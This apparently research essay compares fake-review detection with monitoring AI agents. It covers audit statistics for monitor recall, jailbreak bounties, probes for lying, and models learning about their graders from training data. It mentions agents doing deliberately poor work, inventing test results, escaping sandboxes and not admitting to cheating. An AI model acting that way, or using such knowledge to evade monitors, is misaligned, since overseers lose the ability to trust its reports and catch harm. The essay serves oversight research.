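Random audits are much less useful when bad sessions are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions and correctly flags 90 bad ones. Auditors then thoroughly examine a random sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong. When a sample of n items contains no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad items is about 3/n, which here is 0.15%. The monitor could therefore have missed as many as 1,500 bad sessions, so its recall could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

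To show that recall is at least 90%, auditors would need to examine about 250,000 sessions and find no misconduct in any of them. Developers can reduce the work by focusing on sessions where an agent had enough access to do serious harm. They also have to rely more on planted misconduct, which gives less certain results because the examples are staged.

### Missing complaints and prices

Buyers who feel cheated by fake reviews sometimes complain or leave a one-star rating. When an agent does deliberately poor work or invents a test result, the user may never notice, and misconduct inside an AI company may have no outside victim. Asking the model whether it misbehaved is a poor substitute for complaints. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have honestly misunderstood the rules, but their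 answers would still make bad labels.

Developers also lack a market price like that of a fake review, though they can create something close to one for attacks by users. If a company offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and skilled testers stop claiming it, the system has probably become harder to break. The number of hours AISI's testers need to break it is a similar measure. Neither measure works for misconduct by the model itself, because a model doesn't sell its misconduct or choose tasks by comparing rewards with wages.

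In other respects a developer has far more control than a review site. It can read the model's activations, whereas a review site can't see what a reviewer is thinking, though probes that check activations for lying can fail on unfamiliar lies or after training. A developer can also keep a monitor's flags out of training and out of the model's view. It can't hide much from users, because they can see when a request is refused.

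Keeping monitors secret from a model can also fail, because the model may learn about them from its training data. Højmark and colleagues changed how models behaved by training them on invented documents about their graders, so real articles describing a company's monitors could plausibly affect the next model trained on them.

### Which lessons carry over

The table compares lessons from fake reviews with the evidence on each opponent. "Lacking" means that no good experiment or well-documented case settles the point.

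| Lesson from fake reviews | Users who attack safeguards | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on fixed tests are too optimistic once opponents respond | Supported: a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak | Supported in training, mostly lacking for deployed models |
| Staged misconduct is an imperfect stand-in for the real kind | Lacking | Supported, but the loss in accuracy varies widely |
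| Better generators leave fewer signs in the text | Lacking | Contradicted for recognizing machine writing, supported for written reasoning |
| Signals tied to the goal last longer | Lacking | Some support from the most complicated sandbox escapes |
| Groups reveal themselves by what they share | Lacking | Supported by the agents' message board, but similar behavior proves little among copies |
| Raising the cost of each attempt deters misconduct | Partly contradicted, because one jailbreak can serve many people | Mostly contradicted, because agents don't pay for attempts |
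| Slow detection lets misconduct pay | Lacking | Lacking |
| A few thousand random checks can reveal falling recall | Lacking | Contradicted when misconduct is very rare |
| Harm is a better target than the number of items caught | Lacking | Lacking |

Existing methods could fill several of the gaps. To measure response speed, a developer could plant misconduct and count the further actions the agent takes before anyone stops it. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions between hourly reviews. Anthropic uses both monitors that review logs afterward and controls that can block an action. Comparing the harm under each would show how much the delay adds.

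Harm is harder to measure. Dou and colleagues could use earlier research to estimate a fake review's effect on restaurant revenue, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI agents. A developer could start with rough weights, such as counting a leak of customer data as equal to 1,000 false progress reports, and check whether changing the weights changes which monitor it would choose. If one monitor is better under every reasonable set of weights, the developer doesn't need exact ones.

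The most useful missing evidence about users is probably how long a jailbreak keeps working after people start sharing it. Developers could publish that figure without describing the jailbreak, and it would be more comparable to the lifetime of a fake review than the hours testers spend finding a first jailbreak.
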